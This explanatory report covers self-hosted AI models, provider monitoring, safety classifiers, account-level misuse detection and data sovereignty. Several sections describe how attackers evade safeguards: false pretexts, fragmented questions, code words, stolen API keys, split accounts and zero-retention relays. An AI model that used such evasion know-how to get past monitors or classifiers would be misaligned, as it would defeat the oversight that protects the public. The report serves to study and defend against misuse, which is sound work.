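# Self-hosted AI models and safeguards that depend on the provider: sovereignty, monitoring and revocation

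## How the place where a model runs decides who can watch it and stop it

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on machines the customer controls, instead of sending requests to the company that developed it. Governments and regulated firms increasingly want to self-host, mainly to keep control of sensitive data and secure a dependable supply. But developers have built many of their protections against misuse around machines they run themselves, where they can examine what a user is doing and close the account if necessary. Self-hosting weakens those protections. How much depends on the arrangement, because the term covers several that leave the developer with very different powers.

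### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and APIs

A trained language model consists mostly of its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The weights need a program to carry out the arithmetic they encode. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), that program is usually simple to rewrite, so anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware effectively has the model.

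Inference means using a trained model. A computer runs an input (the prompt) through the model's weights to produce an output, and the computer's operator can ordinarily read both. Encrypting the prompt in transit does not prevent this, because the computer has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Much of the dispute over self-hosting is about who operates that computer.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model on additional data to adapt it to a task such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so it matters who can do it and on what terms.

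An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. A customer who uses a model through an API sends prompts to someone else's servers and gets answers back, while the model's weights stay on those servers.

### What a provider can do with a model it hosts

A company that offers its model only through an API keeps considerable control over it. The researcher Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for this approach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as providing capabilities through controlled interfaces so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

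That control consists of four powers. The provider can see the prompts, outputs and pattern of activity on an account. It can block a request, typically with a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks prompts or outputs. It can identify the account holder, though when a customer has built its own product on the model, the provider may not know who uses that product. And it can revoke access for one account or for a whole country.

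The provider's fifth power is to change the safeguards after release. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards, the provider of a hosted model can update a classifier on its own servers, and every customer then has the fix, whether or not they want it. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

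A model's trained tendency to refuse is separate from these powers. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. The effects of training are stored in the weights, so they are copied along with them. The usage policy is a contract, and the real-time safeguards are separate software that someone has to run and whose findings someone has to act on.

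### From the provider's API to open weights

Researchers usually describe model release as a gradient, following Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use and modify. Both scales measure how much a developer gives to the public. Neither has a level that properly fits closed weights installed by a developer on one customer's machines, although Solaiman's gated downloads come close. For self-hosting, a more useful scale ranks deployments by what the provider can still do once the model is running.

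When a model runs on its provider's own API, one company holds all the powers to monitor and stop it. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, monitors all API use for abuse by default. According to its developer documentation, it keeps the logs for up to 30 days, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Solaiman noted in 2023 that cloud access lets a provider track users, watch for risky behaviour and limit the rate of requests.

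Many customers buy access from a cloud company instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through a service called Bedrock, where AWS and the developer share control. AWS looks for abuse, asks the account holder for information when it finds a possible violation, and may suspend customers who break the terms or do not answer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It does not pass the content it retains to the developers. A developer exerts influence through the conditions on which it lets AWS sell the model. Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS does the reviewing, and a customer who has not consented ordinarily cannot call those models, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

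That arrangement has already changed once. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention with human review. The model worked with no other setting, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. With every earlier model, the data had stayed inside AWS. AWS now shares no content with model developers and calls the old setting legacy. The changes in terms altered who could see the data, even though the model ran on Bedrock throughout.

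**Hosted, with zero data retention or regional processing.** Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards prompts and answers after processing a request. It loses its record of past use, but it still runs the model, knows which account is using it and can close that account. OpenAI requires approval for ZDR and makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans submitted images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

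Data residency, a commitment about the region where data sits, changes less than the name might suggest. OpenAI offers ten regions. Only the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates come with local inference. In the other seven, including the United Kingdom, Japan and India, OpenAI commits to storing content locally but may process it elsewhere. Account details, usage statistics and similar data may leave any of the ten regions. Anthropic also sells regional storage and inference, according to its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. A firm in Singapore can therefore have its prompts stored in Singapore while an American company holds the weights, runs the classifiers and decides whether the account stays open. Storing data locally does not itself reduce what the provider sees. However, OpenAI offers regional storage outside the United States only to customers approved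 for ZDR or another of its special retention arrangements, so a customer who asks for local storage may also end up with a provider that sees less.

Google sells its closed Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres through a product line called Google Distributed Cloud. In the connected version, Google manages hardware on the customer's site and links it to Google Cloud for "unified operations". Such a link could carry usage reports to the vendor, and updates or a shut-off command to the customer's machine. Whether it does depends on how the vendor builds the product and what terms the customer accepts, so the arrangement alone doesn't generally show which of these powers a vendor has.

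OpenAI's February 2026 deal to supply models for classified systems of the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, shows how much a provider may care about that line. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs, including classifiers it can update, and with no models on edge devices, meaning computers out in the field. OpenAI contends that this design lets it verify for itself that the Department respects the agreed limits. A leaked memorandum attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the safety layer "safety theater". Whether or not the safeguards work, their design requires OpenAI to have access to the system after delivery.

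The air-gapped version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud runs inside the customer's perimeter, disconnected from both the internet and Google Cloud. It became generally available in August 2025, when the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies among the early adopters of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud.

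The best evidence of what a vendor loses behind such a barrier comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, because the Department had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that once a model is deployed on the Department's national security systems, Anthropic cannot view the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The government version, Claude Gov, includes a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic supplies the model through partner platforms and cloud companies help test it, so this is not quite the same as a model running in the customer's own building,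 but the difference does not seem to affect Anthropic's powers.

Nobody can patch the deployed model, so Anthropic can change its safeguards only by training a new model to replace it. The Department and its cloud suppliers test each replacement before approving it. During the litigation, the Department dropped its claim about a mid-operation shut-off and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. The Department's remaining fear of sabotage therefore concerned the same process that Anthropic would need to use to improve a safeguard.

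Anyone can download a model released with **open weights**, and the developer may never learn who did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) starts from the premise that such a release cannot be revoked, so it emphasises earlier choices, such as opening access in stages. Hosting sites like Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still use a stored copy or find one elsewhere. Users can also fine-tune a model so that it no longer refuses requests. Solaiman observed that size limits use somewhat, because large models need hardware that many people lack. Researchers are also developing watermarks for weights and methods of inferring which base model a variant descends from. These may help to recognise a copy, but they don't let the developer switch it off.

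The table lists what remains to the developer at each step, including where another company runs the machines.

| Deployment | See use | Block a request | Identify the user | Revoke access | Change safeguards after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Yes | Yes | Yes, the account holder | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Resold through a cloud company | Depends on the terms; on Bedrock today, the reseller only | Mostly through the reseller | Usually the reseller only | Through the reseller | Yes, through new versions and conditions of sale |
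| Hosted with ZDR | During processing; little or no record afterwards | Yes | Yes, the account holder | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted with regional processing only | Yes | Yes | Yes, the account holder | Yes | Yes |
| Closed weights on premises, connected | Possible, if the product reports back | Possible | The customer organisation; individuals only if the product reports them | Possible | Possible, through updates |
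| Closed weights, air-gapped | No | No | The customer organisation only | No, though it can withhold future versions | Only with a new model that the customer agrees to install |
| Open weights | No | No | No | No | Only with a new version that nobody has to adopt |

Several of the proposed compromises are meant to change the lower rows of the table. One uses an attested enclave, a protected area of a processor that can prove to a remote party which software it is running. Some chips could also carry limits on where they can be used or who can use them.

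### "On-premises" and "open-weight"

People often treat self-hosted models and open models as the same thing, perhaps because until recently the two went together in practice. In April 2025 an analyst told the trade publication TechTarget, in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, that firms unwilling to use a cloud API had been limited to open models such as Meta's Llama and those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Gemini was the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises.

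"On-premises" describes where a model runs, while "open-weight" describes who may have the weights. Gemini on an isolated rack in a ministry is on-premises and closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, but customers can also use it as a hosted service on Bedrock. AWS can then see and block requests, although it exempts the gpt-oss models from the retention of flagged traffic that it applies to OpenAI's closed models. A user who dislikes the host's rules can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. The distinction matters for policy because a vendor of closed on-premises models knows its customer, has a contract with it, and can decline to supply the next version. The developer of an open model often has no contract with its users and doesn't know who they are. A closed model that is stolen or leaked can't be recalled any more than an open one can, though Bengio and colleagues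 knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

### A ministry with an isolated network

A foreign ministry might want a capable model on an isolated network to summarise diplomatic cables. The vendor, or a government able to compel it, might use any connection to that network to read the cables or switch the model off during a crisis. The vendor could promise not to, but the ministry may have no way to check, so it prefers to have no connection. This worries the vendor, which would receive no log if an official, or an intruder with an official's password, asked the model for help breaking into other computers. The vendor also could not remotely repair the model's trained refusals if they failed, or recall the weights if they leaked. The ministry could monitor its own staff, and might well do it better than a company overseas, but the vendor could not verify that it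 was doing so.

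## How providers detect misuse and cut users off

A provider that hosts a model can check the same request several times. The model may refuse it, a separate classifier may block it, and an investigator may review it weeks later and close the account that sent it. The model needs only the current conversation to refuse a request, but an investigator needs the stored text, a record of who sent it and permission to read it. Many self-hosting customers want to keep that text, and control over who reads it, to themselves.

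### One request through the layers

A customer might ask a hosted model to search a company's servers for weaknesses and say that the company hired them to test its security. This may be true, because penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, but much of what they type looks the same as what a criminal would type.

The model's trained refusals are the first safeguard, but the model has little information beyond the conversation, so a false explanation can be enough to get past them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a 2025 campaign whose operators got Claude to treat their attacks as defensive testing by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

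Safety classifiers run during an exchange, and some can stop an answer partway. They need readable text only while the exchange lasts, so they still work under zero data retention. They have trouble judging a request to search a company's servers, because a legitimate customer and a malicious one could word it the same way.

Account-level analysis looks at a customer's requests over time. One such search means little, but a customer who asks for searches of thirty unrelated organisations in a week probably doesn't have a contract with all of them. To notice this, the provider has to store the prompts and answers, or at least a record of which requests the classifiers flagged and when.

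Providers also look for links between accounts, because a banned user can open a new one. Network addresses, payment details and sign-up patterns can connect accounts whose prompts have nothing in common, and a provider may hold such data even when it discards every prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account used to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies, relay machines that hide where traffic comes from, and found that a group of accounts it had already banned used the same proxies.

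Human investigators then read the material. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. This requires reading the text itself, and some customers accept automated scanning of their data but not human review. OpenAI has a separate arrangement for each. Private Retention with Private Safety Processing stores content in encrypted logs and bars human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, staff may read content that the classifiers flag.

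If the investigators conclude that the customer was breaking into companies, the provider can ban the account, tell the police and warn the victims. Banning the account requires only control of the service, but warning the victims usually requires the stored text as well, because the account details don't show whom the customer was attacking. Providers also use what the investigators learn to update their automated checks. After studying a set of accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its other automated detectors to cover the behaviour it had found.

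### How well classifiers work, and what they cost

The most detailed public measurements of safety classifiers come from Anthropic researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a universal jailbreak is especially worrying because a novice would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

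Their method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes sample questions and answers for each category. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these samples and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. They then use the examples to fine-tune two classifiers, one of which checks the prompt. The other estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

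Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their safeguard. They invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of them got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later, more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers never tested this later version, so the prototype's results don't show how well it would resist them.

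One apparently successful attack on the prototype resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found ways past the classifiers. Some scattered fragments of a forbidden question across a longer, innocent-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to answer in code words, which a classifier that received only the answer could not interpret. These attacks also make the model perform worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the last two figures worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces performance less.

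Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. It caught code words much more easily but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of traffic, to the larger one. The smaller classifier can tolerate a fairly high rate of false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

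The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes large arrays of internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the content is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little work. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer. In the production design, the probe passes about 5.5%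 of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe needs the internal state of the model it guards, so it has to run on the same machines, and whoever operates those machines can leave it out.

The table gives their results. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got more than five of eight target questions answered, each at least half as fully as an unprotected model would answer it.

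| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing, but the security gain is less certain because so few high-risk vulnerabilities were found. At the rate found for the older pair, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the target questions and the rewards between tests. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with much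 effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that improvement came before they added the probe and the cascade. Still, most customers would hardly notice one refusal in two thousand requests. A low refusal rate may be easier to achieve for weapons chemistry than for other subjects, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent.

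### Fable 5 and the deliberate false alarm

Misuse is harder to detect in cybersecurity, because defenders need to find the same weaknesses that attackers do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this problem in Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners. Classifiers account for much of the difference between the two products.

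Anthropic deliberately set those classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so a jailbreak that shifts the boundary a little will usually reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. A customer whose request falls inside it gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which makes a mistaken block less disruptive. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's launch figure that the switch happens in under 5% of sessions, including those blocked over biology and chemistry. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, but the difference in scale is clear.

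Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Their report led to the US export controls that took the model offline for most of June. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had only reached into the safety margin.

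Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The fix took less than three weeks. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many.

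The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion.

### Why a provider cannot ban on one flag

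A wide safety margin is tolerable when the only penalty is that a weaker model answers. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be harder to justify, as some invented numbers show.

Even a good classifier can raise far more false alarms than true ones when malicious requests are rare. If 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, a classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Halving the false-positive rate still leaves about 5,000 false alarms.

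Counting flags by account changes the odds. Say each account sends 20 requests, so there are 500,000 accounts, and the malicious requests all come from five of them. The provider investigates an account only if the classifier flags at least five of its requests. Assume too that the attackers disguise their work well enough for the classifier to catch each request only half the time. If the flags are independent of each other, the chance that a malicious account collects five or more is

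1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The numbers in brackets count the ways 20 requests can produce zero, one, two, three or four flags. A harmless account with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each request has about a one in 65 billion chance of reaching five flags. A much weaker classifier now identifies nearly all the malicious accounts and almost no harmless ones.

This result doesn't hold when some of the users are real security researchers. Their requests are full of exploits and network scans, so a researcher who triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again, and false alarms concentrate on the same people. If 500 of the accounts belonged to such researchers and the classifier flagged 30% of their requests, they would account for 3,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and the overall false-positive rate could still be 0.1%. But about 76% of the researchers would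 reach five flags, putting some 380 innocent accounts on the provider's list alongside the five malicious ones.

The grouping still helps a good deal, because a team can examine 385 accounts far more easily than 10,000 separate alarms. Raising the threshold would not help much more, since a busy penetration tester may well collect more flags than a careful thief. The evidence that distinguishes them, such as an employer, a contract or the consent of the target's owner, is usually outside the prompts. Attackers can also keep each account below five flags by spreading their work over many accounts, which the provider then has to recognise as belonging together.

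### What monitoring has caught

A 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, shows that monitoring patterns of activity can reveal misuse that is hard to see in individual requests, but only after a delay. The operators built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to Claude, which did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic said each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, according to Anthropic, which corrected its earlier figure of thousands per second. The sustained activity eventually revealed the operation.

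Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its extent, banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic has not published when the campaign began or how many accounts it banned, so it is unclear how long the operators went unnoticed.

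Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It closed more accounts than that over the period, but the analysis covers only cases with enough detail for a thorough study.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it chose as notable rather than typical cases. In the cyber cases, the bans mostly came after serious harm. A group Anthropic links to Russian espionage had targeted more than 20 organisations and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network had copied more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. A lone French-speaking activist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European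 politics, and had published personal data on supporters of a political movement.

Providers seem to do better against propaganda, because operators often use the model to prepare material before they publish it. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising company had used to run about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles on them, in roughly 20 languages, but real readers hardly responded to most of the material it found.

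OpenAI's latest such report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators had also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. OpenAI banned the accounts linked to both campaigns, but the bans could not retract what the operators had already published, and human employees had produced much of the research centre's output anyway.

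Some of these discoveries began with a tip. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic because a group of investigators who track the Wagner mercenary company alerted it. In these cases the provider's own detectors did not find the misuse first, but its records were essential for confirming it.

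Almost all of this evidence comes from the providers, who can only describe the misuse they found, so outsiders cannot calculate what share they catch. Providers also seldom say how long an operation ran before they noticed it. The cases do show that stored records of activity let a provider find and stop operations that got past the model's refusals and the classifiers.

### How attackers get around it

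Every layer of monitoring that looks beyond a single request depends on knowing which requests come from the same person, and attackers can hide this in several ways. One is to steal a customer's API key, the secret code a program uses to identify its account. The thief gets free use of the model, and the activity appears under the victim's name. In the cases Anthropic published in September, criminals used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and the French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the activity with the real owners' traffic.

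Resellers create the opposite problem by making many users appear as one. The account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a provider could learn little about any one of them from the account's history. The customer who wanted the application finished it in about an hour. Banning a reseller's accounts may not help for long. Anthropic says that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them, and can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

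Attackers can also divide a job between companies, so that each provider sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different points in their work. A Chinese studio did this with a network of fake dating apps. Claude played the invented partners, while other companies' models produced pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look genuine. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude's characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026.

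A provider can sometimes read everything a user writes and still not know whether to cut them off. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to design or redesign toxins in largely medical programmes that could also have produced weapons. Its biology classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts for evading its regional restrictions, a violation that is much easier to judge than a scientist's intentions.

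Misuse is particularly hard to detect and stop when customers have zero data retention. In May 2026 the same classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and got partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

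Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology needs checks on who the user is and at least some retained data. It had an interest in that conclusion, because the 30-day retention rule it introduced with Fable 5 applied even to most customers who had zero retention, as Anthropic's support pages explain. The chikungunya case does support the conclusion, though. The classifier stopped the request without any stored history, but stopping the people who kept sending such requests took much more. Anthropic has since devised a replacement for the retention rule, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The new system keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and is meant to find misuse spread across many requests. It entered public beta on 24 November 2026, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for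 Detecting AI Misuse*.

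## What governments and firms want from self-hosting

Customers usually have ordinary reasons for wanting a provider to see less. A hospital wants to keep patient records from an outside company, a ministry fears that a foreign government could cut off its service, and a publisher wants a model trained on its own archive. Politicians and vendors call all of this "sovereignty". European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the European Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as a capacity to "exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open to the world. That definition is too general to use as a technical specification. The word covers at least five separate demands, and self-hosting meets some much better than others.

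| Demand | What it takes technically | Is self-hosting necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nobody outside a circle the customer chooses can read prompts, answers or logs | No, if the customer trusts the provider to delete them or uses hardware that shuts the provider out | No. Usage reports, outside tools and the customer's own staff can still leak text |
| Freedom from foreign legal orders | No company that a foreign state can compel holds the data or can stop the service | No. A host beyond that state's reach will do | Only if the owner of the machines and anyone with remote access are also beyond its reach |
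| Continuity | A working copy of a model, with hardware and staff to run it, that no outsider can switch off | The copy has to be beyond the vendor's reach, but a trusted host can hold it | No. Chips fail, licences can expire and the model ages |
| Freedom to decide uses | No outsider can block a request, and the customer can change the model's refusals | Not for uses the provider accepts; usually yes for the rest | Not with closed weights, which come with a contract and trained refusals |
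| Inspection and adaptation | Access to the weights and, for a full audit, to the training data and code | The customer needs the weights but can rent the machines | No. A sealed product may hide its weights, and open weights often come without their training data |

### Keeping data from the provider and from foreign courts

Firms worry about employees who paste confidential text into public AI tools. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) gives customer proposals and internal reports as examples. Zero retention only prevents the provider from keeping copies of prompts, while self-hosting also keeps the prompts off the provider's computers, as long as the product does not send data back to the provider. Even then, a model that searches the web sends its queries to whoever runs the search service, and a curious employee may find a colleague's prompts more easily in the firm's own logs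 than in a provider's.

The fear of foreign courts has a legal basis in the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 during a dispute over e-mails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The act requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. The authorities still need a warrant or another valid order, which a company can contest in court. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

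Storing data in Europe does not protect it from US court orders if an American company controls it. Self-hosting helps because it can change who controls the data. An American developer that delivers a model to an isolated network and receives nothing back has no prompts to hand over. A firm that runs an open model on computers rented from an American cloud company is less protected, because a US court can still send an order to the cloud company. The firm might be better off buying the same model as a service from a European host, although that would not be self-hosting.

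France has built this reasoning into SecNumCloud, a certificate that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. Since 2022, the rules have required providers to have their head office in the EU and limited non-EU shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. A 2024 law requires French state bodies to use services with this kind of protection when they put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud. Certified services can still use American technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France and obtained the certificate in December 2025. A US court would have trouble ordering S3NS to disclose anything, but S3NS still needs Google for updates.

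### The International Criminal Court's e-mail

Europeans who worry about continuity of service often cite a case that did not involve AI. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

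Many commentators concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court, but its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft did acknowledge being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, since the court as a whole kept its service while the official lost his account. The public record does not show who decided to disconnect him, or under how much pressure.

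In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would nonetheless replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German federal government. If openDesk's supplier withdraws, the court can keep running the copy it has or hire another firm to run it.

To keep an AI model working, the customer needs the weights, software to run them, suitable chips, people who can repair the system, and a licence or key that doesn't expire when the vendor stops responding. A second supplier is a cheaper precaution and protects well against one company's failure or change of terms, but much less against a government if both suppliers are in the same country. In June 2026, for example, a US order took Anthropic's newest models offline nine days after the European Commission had published a package of sovereignty proposals, as Mondaq's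 *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out.

### Europe's procurement rules

The Commission already scores sovereignty in its own purchasing. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework assigns bidders a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal exposure, control of data and AI, and the supply chain. Bidders must reach a minimum level on each objective, and a weighted score then counts towards the award. The framework binds only bidders in tenders that use it.

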